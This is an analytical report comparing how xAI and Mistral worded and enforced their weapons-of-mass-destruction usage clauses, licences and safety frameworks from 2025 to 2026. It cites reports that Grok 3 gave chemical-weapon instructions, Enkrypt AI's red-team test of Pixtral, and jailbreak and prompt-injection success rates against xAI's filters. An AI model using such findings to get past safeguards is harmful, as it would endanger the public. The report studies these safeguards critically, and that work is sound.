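The weapons line has the same wording in both versions. It is the third of four items under "Do not harm people or property", and the other three, which forbid critically harming human life, acting on other people's behalf without authority, and destroying property, are also unchanged. The first item keeps a grammatical error, "Critically harm or promoting critically harming human life", that anyone redrafting the weapons line would probably have corrected.

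In the newer policy, xAI also added a long list of illegal, harmful and abusive activities above the old list, and both lists forbid critically harming human life and acting for others without authority. xAI seems to have inserted the new list without changing the old one. It made a few small edits elsewhere, such as dropping the words "as you see fit" from the 2025 policy's statement that people were free to use the service within the rules.

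xAI could in theory have changed the weapons line after January 2025 and then changed it back. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, captured one text of the policy on 12 July 2026 and a later one, dated 14 August, on 16 October. The only sentence from the July text in ConductAtlas' *AUP Policy Evolution Over Time* (2026) is one that appears in both of xAI's versions, so it does not show whether the January 2025 text was still in force that summer. But a temporary rewording seems unlikely, because xAI would have had to restore the old line exactly.

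### Where the new bans came from

Until 2026, xAI's consumer terms, its contract with individual users, had their own list of forbidden uses. The policy's new list is largely an expanded copy of that one. xAI revised the terms at least six times after January 2025, so most of the bans can be dated more precisely from the terms than from the policy alone.

| Effective date | Document | What was new among the forbidden uses |
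|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | Policy and consumer terms | Starting point: weapons line in the policy, high-stakes automated decisions in the terms |
| 14 February 2025 | Consumer terms | Nothing |
| 7 April 2025 | Consumer terms | Distilling, access by bots, pro-terrorist activities |
| 9 June 2025 | Consumer terms | Scraping and reselling inputs or outputs, distilling model data |
| 10 April 2026 | Consumer terms | Manipulating the service |
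| 12 May 2026 | Enterprise terms | Violating people's control over their name, likeness, image and voice; impersonation |
| 14 August 2026 | Policy | Most of the consumer list, plus altering real people's images and much else |
| 27 October 2026 | Consumer terms | List removed; the terms now refer to the policy |

The table leaves out a November 2025 revision of the consumer terms. Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* mainly describes changes concerning xAI's online encyclopedia and the rules on when and where users can sue. None of the lists in the other versions of the consumer terms mentions weapons.

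Distilling means training one model on the outputs of another, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. xAI first forbade individual users to do this in its consumer terms of 7 April 2025. It gave no reason, but judging by the timing, it was most likely responding to concerns about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In late January OpenAI had said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which gave other American companies a reason to tighten their terms. A distilled copy could lack the original's safeguards, so the ban has some bearing on weapons, but xAI lists distilling with reselling and reverse engineering as harm to its service.

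The ban on pro-terrorist activities is the change closest to Ekenstam's complaint. xAI added it to the rule against critically harming human life in the same April revision, the first after his posts. It could be a response to the Grok 3 reports, but laws on terrorist content online, such as the EU's 2021 regulation, are at least as plausible a source. Both explanations are guesses, though the phrase doesn't mention weapons, and a response to a chemical-weapons scare would more likely have named chemical weapons.

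The ban on high-stakes automated decisions appears in only the newer of the two policies, but it was already in xAI's consumer terms of 2 January 2025, so it cannot be a response to later events. The decisions it covers (credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, law and medicine) nearly match the list in Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. The similar wording makes that law a plausible model, though this is again an inference. By moving the ban into the policy, xAI extended it to developers and businesses, whom the consumer terms do not bind.

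The ban on altering real people's images is the only one of the four that was still missing from xAI's consumer terms in April 2026. The new policy forbids "undressing or nudifying" real people, or otherwise altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context. The ban was probably a response to misuse of xAI's own image tool. xAI released a version with a "spicy" mode in July 2025. According to Duong (2026), in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, media and regulators had been reporting since December that people were using it to make sexually suggestive images of young women and girls. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. xAI doesn't mention any of this in the policy, so the link is an inference, but a much firmer one than the others.

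The old policy already forbade depicting real people "in a pornographic manner", but xAI wrote a more specific rule after the image scandal. It did not do the same for weapons after the Grok 3 reports. One difference is that regulators were investigating the images. Another is that users were harming other people with the images, which a rule for users can address. Ekenstam, by contrast, had reported a fault in the model, and nobody had reported a user making a weapon with Grok's help.

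### What the nine words cover

The weapons clause binds users rather than the model, and it uses the narrow verb "develop". A person who asks Grok for help with a weapon he means to make breaks the clause by asking, because he is using the service to develop one. Someone who sends the same words out of curiosity, or to test the model, is not developing anything. On an ordinary reading, someone who posts Grok's instructions online for others to use isn't either, although that could do more harm than one person's failed attempt.

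xAI has some room to read the clause more broadly. It introduces the four items with "things like", which makes them examples, and it could treat publishing instructions for a weapon as promoting critical harm to human life. Since 27 October 2026, xAI's consumer terms have also forbidden using the service to help another person engage in harmful activities. That comes closer to covering the person who posts the instructions than the weapons clause does.

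The clause lists biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear or radiological ones, which would have to fall under "weapons of mass destruction", a term xAI does not define. That term plainly includes a nuclear bomb. A device that scatters radioactive material is less clear, because it would probably kill far fewer people. US criminal law counts such a device as a weapon of mass destruction, but it also counts ordinary bombs, and prosecutors used the statute against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. Using the legal definition would therefore extend the clause far beyond CBRN. Anthropic's rewritten clause is clearer because it lists CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. The gap in xAI's clause probably matters little in practice, since xAI decides whether someone has broken its policy.

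xAI states no exception for research. A chemist looking for an antidote doesn't need one, because an antidote is not a weapon. A laboratory that makes a small amount of a nerve agent to test protective equipment has more reason to worry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, allows limited work for protective purposes, while xAI's clause has no equivalent wording. The only exemption in the policy is for people who circumvent safeguards with xAI's approval, and it belongs to a different rule.

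### Applying the clause to Ekenstam

Nothing suggests that Ekenstam wanted to make a weapon. He did not break the weapons clause under the ordinary meaning of "develop", and he avoided promoting harm by redacting his screenshot.

He may have broken a different xAI rule, which forbade circumventing its safeguards without approval, but it is unknown whether he used a jailbreak. The answer may also depend on where he used Grok, because xAI's consumer terms at the time did not cover Grok on X.

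xAI would not have needed to show a breach to close his account, because the February 2025 terms also let it act when someone's use could cause risk or harm to anyone. There is no sign that it took any such step against him.

A stricter clause would not have changed Grok 3's answer. If xAI had banned all questions about chemical weapons, Ekenstam would have been in breach, but so would a nursing student asking how to treat nerve-agent poisoning. A clearer clause might have helped a little by giving engineers a better description of what the model should refuse, but xAI's draft risk management framework already described safeguards for weapons of mass destruction that same month.

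### The terms for businesses

xAI's separate terms for developers and businesses do not mention weapons in their lists of restrictions either. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, a version from April 2025 with blank signature lines, is the kind of contract that software companies attach to their listings on cloud marketplaces, although it does not name one. Its twelve restrictions include reselling the service, reverse engineering it and spreading malware. For weapons, xAI relies on a customer's general duties to obey the law and to comply with the Acceptable Use Policy.

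xAI's enterprise terms of 9 June 2025 have almost the same list, and the changes in the version of 12 May 2026 concern likeness, impersonation and enforcement. In the terms of 27 October 2026, xAI replaced the list with a general restriction and made the policy part of the contract, in whatever form the policy takes from time to time. xAI could therefore strengthen the weapons clause for its business customers by editing a single web page.

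The clause also reaches people who have no contract with xAI. The October terms require a company that builds its own chatbot on Grok to hold its users to rules at least as protective as xAI's, and to cut off an offender when xAI reasonably asks. xAI therefore relies on that company to put the weapons clause in its own terms and enforce it.

The closest wording on weapons elsewhere is an export clause in xAI's consumer terms of 9 June 2025, which requires users to comply with US export law, including the regulations on arms. Those laws restrict exports that would support chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes. But someone in the US who asks Grok a question and keeps the answer is not exporting anything, so the clause would rarely matter in a case like Ekenstam's.

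### Enforcement

Account termination was the most severe penalty in the policy in both 2025 and 2026. Anyone can report a violation through a menu in Grok or by email. xAI promises to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as US law requires of online providers. It makes no similar promise in the policy about someone who appears to be building a weapon.

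xAI can also look for violations itself. Its February 2025 consumer terms allowed automated systems to analyse conversations for safety purposes and a "limited number" of staff to review them for possible misuse. In the October 2026 version the staff are simply "authorized personnel". An unclear verb makes their job harder, because a reviewer who reads a question about a nerve agent has to guess whether the person is developing a weapon or just curious.

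xAI's powers over business customers became more explicit. In June 2025 it could suspend a customer at once for a material violation. The May 2026 terms added that xAI may monitor accounts for breaches of the policy and terminate them immediately. Since October it has also been able to block particular inputs or outputs without notice, which gives a filter a clear basis in the contract. The October terms are gentler in one respect, since customers usually get at least two business days to fix a problem before a suspension. Illegal activity is an exception, so this would be unlikely to protect a customer who was making a chemical weapon.

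xAI can hardly enforce the weapons clause after the fact against business customers who use zero data retention, an option in its enterprise terms by May 2026. Under this option, xAI deletes a conversation once it has delivered the answer, or within an hour of finishing the request if that comes sooner. It keeps no copy for any purpose, including safety. xAI can still stop a dangerous exchange while it is happening, but if its filter misses one, only the customer can have a record of it.

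xAI's policies and terms contain no figures on how many accounts it has suspended, how many reports it has received or how many requests it has blocked. An outsider reading these documents cannot tell whether xAI has ever closed an account for breaking the weapons clause.

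## Did Mistral change its weapons clause, and does it cover the Pixtral models?

Mistral does not appear to have changed its weapons clause in response to Enkrypt AI's test. The wording was the same in February 2025, three months before Enkrypt AI published its results, as in November 2025 and May 2026. By November 2025, however, Mistral had added a sentence excluding partners' clouds and its open-source models from the policy's scope. Those are the main ways to reach a Pixtral model outside Mistral's own platform. Of the two models Enkrypt AI tested, the clause clearly covered only Pixtral-12B, which the testers used on Mistral's platform. They used Pixtral-Large on Amazon's Bedrock.

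### A general line about physical harm

Mistral's Usage Policy of 28 November 2025 forbids using its products for illegal activity and gives four examples of content that users must not generate. One is content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, "such as weapons development, military and warfare", or the running of critical infrastructure for energy, transport and water. The policy does not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

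Mistral probably borrowed the wording from OpenAI, whose usage policies of March 2023 barred activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave the same examples in the same order: weapons development, military and warfare, and the management or operation of critical infrastructure in energy, transportation and water. Copying would help explain why Mistral's clause has no detail on CBRN, since OpenAI's list had none either. OpenAI dropped the ban on military uses in January 2024, but Mistral kept it.

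Mistral's clause is broader than xAI's in one respect. xAI forbids users to "develop" weapons, while Mistral forbids them to generate content related to developing weapons. Someone who asks Mistral's assistant for weapons instructions out of curiosity therefore seems to break Mistral's rule, but probably not xAI's.

Read literally, the clause would also forbid a school essay on the First World War, because that is content related to warfare, though Mistral surely doesn't intend this. The heading presents the four items as examples of illegal activity, so the clause could be read as covering only illegal acts, which would allow the essay. But that reading would also allow a licensed arms manufacturer to use Mistral's products, and the words "military and warfare" would prohibit very little, because most of what armies do is legal. Using the products to make a chemical weapon is prohibited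 on either reading, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its member states to make that a crime.

Mistral's drugs item is more specific than its weapons item and covers instructions for trafficking and information on obtaining illegal substances. Ekenstam complained that Grok gave the same kinds of help, instructions and a list of suppliers, for a chemical weapon. Mistral could have written its weapons item the same way but has not.

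Like xAI, Mistral commits to reporting users only for child sexual abuse material. For other illegal use, including weapons, its policy allows it to report users to the police but does not commit it to doing so.

### The versions from February 2025 to October 2026

The latest dated text before Enkrypt AI's report is in French. Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), the general terms in force from 6 February 2025, include the Usage Policy at the end. Its weapons item covers "le développement d'armes, l'armée et la guerre", which matches the English clause. The policy is dated 6 February 2024, probably a typing error for 2025, because it mentions Le Chat, which Mistral did not launch until the end of February 2024.

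Mistral could have changed the clause after February 2025 and restored it by November, but that seems as unlikely as it did for xAI. Mistral did edit the list that contains the clause. The French list has three items, and the English list of November has a fourth, on content that violates other people's rights, such as copyright. The weapons item is the same in both.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Illegal Activities* quotes the clause as it stood on 10 May 2026, a year and two days after Enkrypt AI published its report. The wording is identical to the November version.

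Mistral then revised the policy, effective 11 June 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026), three sentences changed. Vibe replaced Le Chat as the example product. Mistral asked people to report violations through a web form instead of by email or through its Help Center. It also replaced a promise to "investigate promptly" with one to take the necessary measures "as soon as possible". ConductAtlas treats the new promise as looser. But the French policy of February 2025 already promised the necessary measures "dans les meilleurs délais" ("as soon as possible"), so Mistral may just have matched the English to the French.

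ConductAtlas detected another change on 3 September, which added navigation links and a table of contents. The policy was still dated 11 June when ConductAtlas last captured it, on 21 October.

Between November 2025 and September 2026, the policy also gained a rule against compromising the security of Mistral or anyone else. ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and AI Safety Filter Circumvention* interprets it as a ban on jailbreaks. Of all the additions, this rule is the closest to Enkrypt AI's findings, which came from testing the models under attack. The connection is weak, though, because Mistral's general terms of February 2025 already forbade users to bypass its moderation. At most, Mistral repeated an old rule in a second document.

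ConductAtlas did not list this security rule in its change records for June and September, so Mistral probably added it before May, though the service may have missed it. ConductAtlas states on one of its pages about the policy that it has recorded no changes, although it logged changes in May, June and September. The evidence that the weapons clause stayed the same after May 2026 is therefore good but indirect, since it depends on those records being complete.

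### Did the exclusions apply in May 2025?

The French policy of February 2025 does not contain the sentence excluding customers' and partners' infrastructure and open-source models. The sentence was in the English policy by 28 November. Mistral could have added it before or after Enkrypt AI's report of 8 May.

The date does not matter much, because the new sentence mostly spelled out what was already the natural reading. The February policy applied to services on Mistral's own platform, such as Le Chat and La Plateforme, the developer platform later renamed Studio. Models running on Amazon's servers or on somebody's laptop are not on that platform. The general terms also did not apply where Mistral stated that other terms did, and it had separate terms for people who used its models through a cloud provider.

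The added sentence put Pixtral-Large on Bedrock expressly beyond the policy's reach. Only the rough timing supports reading it as a reaction to Enkrypt AI. A more ordinary explanation is that Mistral's lawyers did not want to promise to enforce rules where the company cannot see what people do.

### One forbidden request, four routes

Suppose someone sends a Mistral model the same request for help making a chemical weapon through four channels: Mistral's assistant, its API, Bedrock and a copy of the model on their own computer. Criminal law forbids the request equally in each case. The table uses the mid-2026 terms and assumes that the copy is an open-weight model.

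| Channel | What binds the user, besides the law | Who can see the request | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's assistant | Terms of service and Usage Policy | Mistral | Mistral, by closing the account or telling the police |
| Mistral's API | Business terms and Usage Policy | Mistral, and the company whose app sent it | Both of them |
| Bedrock | AWS's terms and Mistral's terms for partner clouds | AWS, and the company whose app sent it | AWS; Mistral only if someone tells it |
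| Downloaded weights | The model's licence | Only the user | The police, if they find out another way |

Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* require users to comply with the Usage Policy, and its *Additional Terms* (2025) require the same of business customers who use its products on Mistral's infrastructure. The business terms also allow Mistral to monitor use automatically and require customers to report any content they notice that violates the policy.

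A company whose app sends users' questions to Mistral's API is using Mistral's infrastructure, so it must comply with the policy. The policy does not apply if the company runs the model on its own servers. ConductAtlas' *Policy Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* is too broad because it exempts any app a business builds with Mistral's technology.

Mistral may also be unable to review some API conversations later. Under Mistral AI's *Warunki świadczenia usług* (2025), the Polish version of its September 2025 terms, an API customer with a legitimate reason can ask Mistral not to keep its conversations, and Mistral decides whether to agree. If it agrees, it can catch a forbidden request only while processing it, as with xAI's zero-data-retention customers. The terms also let Mistral train its models on conversations its moderation has flagged, even where it would otherwise not train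 on a customer's data. A forbidden request could therefore help teach a later model to refuse, though Mistral does not promise to use it that way.

### Bedrock and "any of our policies"

The terms for Bedrock are harder to interpret. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), effective 28 May 2026, are a contract between Mistral and anyone who uses its models through a cloud provider or reseller. They forbid uses that violate "any of our policies". The Usage Policy is one of those policies, but it does not apply to products on a partner's infrastructure.

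The customer could argue that nobody can violate a policy that does not apply to him. That argument is stronger than the one Mistral could make, that the terms import the policy's rules whatever the policy's own scope. A separate paragraph in the same terms, on models that generate audio, names the Usage Policy and requires customers to comply with it. That requirement would be unnecessary if the general phrase already brought in the whole policy. French law, which governed Mistral's general terms for customers outside the United States in February 2025, also resolves doubts about a standard-form contract against the party that wrote it.

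The argument from the audio paragraph is not conclusive, because contracts often repeat themselves and Mistral's drafting is not always careful. Mistral AI (2026) published its March 2026 terms for customers who run its products on their own servers with words run together and square brackets still in place, and those terms have the same audio paragraph. The answer still matters to a company, because the limit on liability in the partner terms does not protect a customer who breaks these restrictions.

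The dispute makes no practical difference for someone who is making a weapon, because the partner terms also forbid illegal use and let Mistral suspend a customer whose use could harm anyone. But Mistral would not know about such use. It states that it has no access to the infrastructure or to customers' data, except for data in support requests that the partner passes on.

AWS is better placed to act because it runs the servers. Its Bedrock documentation describes automated abuse detection, and its Responsible AI Policy has forbidden customers from using its AI services to harm people. Whether AWS would catch a particular request about chemical weapons depends on its own systems, which Mistral does not control.

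These partner terms are a year newer than Enkrypt AI's test. Microsoft hosted an older set for its own cloud customers, Mistral's *Terms of service - Cloud Usage*, which is probably closer to what a cloud customer accepted before then, though AWS may have used a different text for Pixtral-Large. The older terms excluded Mistral's ordinary terms of use and had no weapons clause among the customer's duties. Customers promised not to use the models for illegal purposes or to harm others. They could switch off Mistral's filters, but were then solely responsible for how they used the output. If a customer broke the rules, Mistral could require the cloud provider to suspend them.

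The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the partner terms incorporate Mistral's conditions for such models. Customers must cooperate with Mistral's safety measures for these models and report a serious incident to Mistral within 48 hours. Mistral may also withdraw such a model if it reasonably decides that the risk has become unacceptable. This power is stronger than the weapons clause because withdrawing a model would stop everyone on Bedrock from using it, whereas enforcing the clause would stop one customer at a time.

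### Armies on their own servers

The exclusion for customers' own infrastructure may also explain how Mistral can ban content related to "military and warfare" while holding contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, which AFP reported in May 2026. The Usage Policy does not apply to an army that runs the models on its own servers, though AFP did not describe how these three use them. Mensch says that a defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" than a supplier to decide on uses, and that Mistral's responsibility is to choose whom it works with.

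### The licences on the Pixtral weights

Downloaded Pixtral models are governed by a licence rather than terms of service. Mistral released Pixtral-12B in September 2024 under Apache 2.0, which xAI also used for Grok-1. The copyright permission in that licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so after Enkrypt AI's report Mistral could not have added a weapons clause to copies already in circulation. It could only have attached new conditions to a new model.

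Pixtral-Large came out two months later under the Mistral Research License, which allows research and other non-commercial use. Businesses need a separate commercial licence. The research licence is a poor substitute for a weapons clause because it restricts the purpose of the work more than its subject. A home chemist might have trouble describing his project as research, but a non-profit laboratory could ask the model about nerve agents without obviously breaching the licence. The published weights are from the November 2024 version, whereas Enkrypt AI tested version 25.02 on Bedrock.

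Mistral's policy exempts "open-source" models, but Pixtral-Large may not qualify because its licence is limited to research, which is not open source in the usual sense. A downloaded copy probably doesn't need the exemption, since the policy covers only products on Mistral's platform and applications.

Mistral also has an arrangement that falls between access through Bedrock and a public download. Under the partner terms, some customers receive a model's weights in confidence and must protect them as they would their own secrets. Mistral marks each copy so that it can tell whose copy leaked, but the mark does not let it see what anyone has asked the model.

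Some developers attach use restrictions to public weights. Meta, for example, publishes its Llama models under a licence with an acceptable use policy that covers weapons. As Klyman described, such rules are hard to enforce when people run models on their own machines. Ending someone's licence also does not delete their copy of the model. The rules are easier to enforce against companies that host a model for others or publish a modified version, because those companies are visible and have something to lose in court.

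A weapons clause would also have meant giving up the open source label for Pixtral-12B, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, does not accept licences that forbid particular fields of use. Mistral could rarely have enforced the clause anyway. These are reasonable arguments against putting one in the licence, but without it the model's own training is the only safeguard that reaches every downloader.

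Mistral may have tried a middle course with a later model. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories* says the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5 prohibits weapons development, and claims that the Usage Policy extends this restriction to downloaded copies. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that covers only Mistral's own platform, so ConductAtlas may have misread the card.

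## What safeguards did xAI build against chemical and biological requests?

xAI left its weapons clause alone, but during 2025 it trained Grok to refuse more, wrote safety instructions into the system prompt and put filters for biology and chemistry in front of the model. It first described the filters in detail on 20 August 2025, six months after Ekenstam's posts, when it published the final version of its risk management framework and a model card for Grok 4. For the next ten months the framework also set a pass mark, under which Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. xAI dropped the pass mark in June 2026.

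### A draft for models that did not exist yet

xAI promised the "heightened safeguards" in its draft of 20 February 2025 for requests with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of leading to large-scale violence, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. It focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage. It did not define "heightened". Besides refusal training and filters, the safeguards it said it might use included "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model's internal processing when it heads towards hazardous output.

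The draft didn't apply to Grok 3, which had been out for three days, because xAI expected it to cover only "future models not currently in development". It probably didn't apply to Grok 4 either. In a data disclosure attached to a later version of the framework, xAI dates the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024, the same month as Grok 3's. Read literally, the draft would have first covered Grok 4.1, which began training around May 2025, but xAI replaced the draft before that model came out. xAI may not have meant the phrase so strictly, but it had made no commitment about the model that Ekenstam was using.

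xAI had also not set final thresholds for its tests. It listed six benchmarks, four in biology and two in cybersecurity, each with a placeholder such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The 15% example was for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions by expert virologists about practical laboratory problems. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and the best language models had already reached 35.4%. The example for the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, was 65%, although GPT-4 had scored 82.2%.

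xAI probably meant to test Grok with its safeguards on, so that a refusal would count as a wrong answer. Its thresholds were below what existing models could score, which makes sense only if it tested that way, and it wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds. A low score would have been ambiguous, since a model that refused to discuss ordinary laboratory work would also score low. None of the six thresholds covered chemistry, the subject of Ekenstam's complaint a few days later.

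### The missed deadline

xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months, which meant by 20 May. It published one on 20 August, three months late. In between, on 9 July, it launched Grok 4 with neither a final framework nor a model card. Fortune (2025) covered the missing safety report on 17 July and cited an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, which found that xAI and every other major AI company still lacked robust safety strategies.

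The delay probably affected the safeguards as well as the paperwork. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt in late August, about seven weeks after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the safeguards "as of this writing", so it is poor evidence of which ones were in place in July.

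### Which requests xAI restricts

In the August framework, xAI replaced the draft's general description with a list of five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should not give detailed information or substantial help. The list covers planning a weapon, getting round controls on supplies and equipment, acquiring or producing agents on official control lists, understanding what makes certain pathogens more dangerous, and carrying out certain laboratory methods with them. xAI says it identified the steps with specialists at SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit), the US standards agency NIST, the think tank RAND and EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists.

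The list restricts requests by subject. xAI's basic refusal policy instead depends on "clear intent" to commit a serious crime, which a curious person's question about a nerve agent doesn't show. The instructions that Ekenstam described would fall under the restriction on producing listed agents whatever his reasons for asking, and the supplier list might fall under the one on supply controls. A nursing student who asks how hospitals treat nerve-agent poisoning should still get an answer if the filters are as narrow as xAI describes.

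xAI might lift the restrictions for vetted users, such as safety auditors or large businesses under contract (the draft had mentioned only auditors). It might also let Grok answer if the information was "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". This second exception is hard to reconcile with xAI's warning in the same framework that models could help automate the compilation of knowledge.

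xAI restricted no radiological or nuclear topics in this way. It argued that states guard nuclear secrets, so Grok had probably not learned any, and that controls on materials would stop anyone from using what it did know. This is more convincing for nuclear bombs than for devices that scatter radioactive material, where secrecy plays a smaller part. xAI did not test Grok 4's abilities in either field and relied on the general refusal policy and the system prompt.

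### How the filters work

According to the August framework, "AI-powered filters" monitor conversations for content that matches the restricted topics. When a filter flags something, the user gets a brief refusal. xAI also lists output filters among its safeguards, but the Grok 4 card describes only input filters. An output filter could catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question, but it is unclear whether Grok 4 had one.

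The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticized xAI for not explaining what its "filters" were or how well they worked. xAI published error rates in November 2025, but it has disclosed little about what the filters are, such as how much of a conversation a filter reads before deciding.

The system prompt is a separate safeguard, and a weaker one in the API, where customers write their own. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (19 September 2025) describes a fixed passage that the company places before the customer's text to remind the model of its safety policy. Customers therefore can't leave out the safety instructions, but they can still add harmful ones. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reported that the newer model was more vulnerable to such instructions. In xAI's automated audit, Grok 4.20 went along with misuse at a rate of 32% when the system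 prompt encouraged it, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model being better at following system prompts in general.

That makes filters outside the model more valuable, but it is unclear how widely xAI still uses them. According to the Grok 4 card, the biology and chemistry filters were in place "across all product surfaces". A year later, xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that it adds such filters "on some deployment surfaces", without identifying them. Grok 4.6 was then available through the API, programming tools, office add-ins and resellers, with the consumer apps and X to follow. xAI may have removed filters from some channels, or it may never have had them everywhere and chosen its wording more carefully the second time. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals in its tests came from the model itself, but this doesn't show that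 the filters were off, because a filter that looks for particular topics would miss many disguised hazards even when it was running.

### One in twenty

xAI has published only one numerical limit on dangerous answers, in the August framework. xAI and SecureBio built an internal set of harmless and restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and xAI would accept a system for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions.

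This was a better kind of threshold than the draft's because it measured refusals directly and included chemistry. But xAI did not publish the number of questions or say whether the limit applied to jailbreaks as well as plain requests, and it set no matching limit on refusals of the harmless questions.

A persistent person could still get an answer at a rate just under 5%. If each attempt had an independent one-in-20 chance of success, 14 attempts would give more than a 50% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question once will usually refuse it again, but people can also learn from a refusal.

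*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI had not disclosed whether Grok 4 met the 5% limit, and argued that meeting it would be little evidence of safety. The first criticism is hard to answer, because xAI published the framework and the model card on the same day and the card has no result for this test. The second seems too harsh for the narrow risk of plain requests, where answering 5% would have been a large improvement on a model that answered nearly everything.

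### Two revisions

xAI renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in December 2025 and rewrote it for 30 June 2026.

| Version | Scale of harm in focus | Accepted answer rate | What sets off heightened safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None; placeholder scores on benchmarks | Requests with a foreseeable risk of mass violence or weapons of mass destruction |
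| August 2025 | The same | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions | The same |
| December 2025 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | The same | The same |
| June 2026 | No figure | None published | Prompts that show intent to develop, use or spread such weapons |

The December 30 version was mostly a copy of the August text. The restricted topics stayed the same, and a stray footnote and page number from August ended up in the middle of a sentence about biology protocols. The main additions were a new definition of a catastrophe, references to outside standards, and audits by the employees responsible for each risk.

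In June, xAI removed the list of restricted topics, the names of the benchmarks and the one-in-20 limit. It still plans to block the critical steps towards a weapon but no longer names them. It promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and has not published the "risk tiers" it refers to. A full assessment must take place at least once a year, and an updated model, a serious incident or a new integration that raises the risk may lead to further tests.

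Some changes made the text stricter. xAI removed both exceptions from the passage on weapons, and the filters now officially cover all CBRN topics. Other changes loosened it. The trigger is now the intent a request shows rather than the risk it poses, which, read literally, would not cover a curious person like Ekenstam. But in xAI's own example, Grok applies heightened safeguards to any request for help making common chemical warfare agents.

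xAI's promises about emergencies also became weaker over time. In the draft, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event. In August 2025 it "may" do so if it decided this was warranted, and the June version mentions only the incident reports that the law requires.

### What xAI's own tests found

xAI's model cards give figures for refusals in general, and sometimes for biology and chemistry separately. The Grok 4 test used thousands of requests with clear criminal intent, in six languages, and a second model judged whether Grok had refused.

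| Model and date of card | Harmful requests answered | The same under jailbreaks | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0% | 0–1% | No refusal figure |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 5–7% | 0–2% | Filter missed 3% of restricted biology and 0% of chemistry; 20% and 12% under attack |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 0–2% | Filter refused "almost all" direct requests |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04–3.9%, depending on the test | Refused 100% of dangerous questions in both |

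The 0% figures are rounded to the nearest whole per cent, so among several thousand requests there could be a dozen or more harmful answers. They also cover crime in general, so a model could do well overall while failing on chemistry. The Grok 4.6 figure comes from a different set of requests, some with well-hidden intent, so the rise from 0% is not evidence that the model got worse.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is the most informative about filters because it reports their mistakes. The misses of 3% and 0% on plain requests would fit within the one-in-20 limit, if xAI measured them on the same questions. The misses under prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in the text to manipulate the system, are well above it. That doesn't mean that one attack in five drew an answer, because a request that gets past the filter still reaches a model trained to refuse. If the model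 answered 7% of those requests and the two layers failed independently, only about 1.4% would succeed. They probably don't fail independently, since the same trick may work on both, and xAI did not publish a combined figure.

The same card reports that Grok 4.1 in reasoning mode answered 7% of plain harmful requests but only 2% when xAI added a jailbreak. Perhaps the jailbreak made bad intent easier for the model to detect. If so, the plain requests, which most people would send, were the harder test.

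xAI described its chemical and biological filters in the Grok 4 card. Eight months later, in the Grok 4.20 card, it called them "initial mitigations" and gave no error rates, so it is unclear whether their miss rates under attack had fallen from the earlier 20% and 12%.

By August 2026, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous question in xAI's internal biology and chemistry sets, up from 97.9% and 96.7% for Grok 4.5. Its refusal accuracy on a radiological and nuclear test run by Scale AI was 97.9%. On a harder set of biology questions that were not malicious but could help with weapons work, it refused 90.7% of the most severe ones. Under xAI's standard jailbreak attacks, it gave disallowed help 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73%, but on the public StrongREJECT jailbreak test the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. xAI did not publish a pass mark for any of these tests, and the perfect scores on its own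 questions may partly mean that the questions had become too easy.

xAI states in the card that Grok 4.6 scores below its framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), but this cannot be checked because the June framework it refers to contains no such thresholds. With its safeguards off, the model scored 67.4% on the VCT, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. As xAI noted in 2025, a high score shows capability and not necessarily danger, but it is hard to see how a threshold more than three times the expert average would be useful.

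Grok 4.6 may not be xAI's latest model for long. Musk was preparing a limited release of Grok 4.8 in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

### What prompted each step

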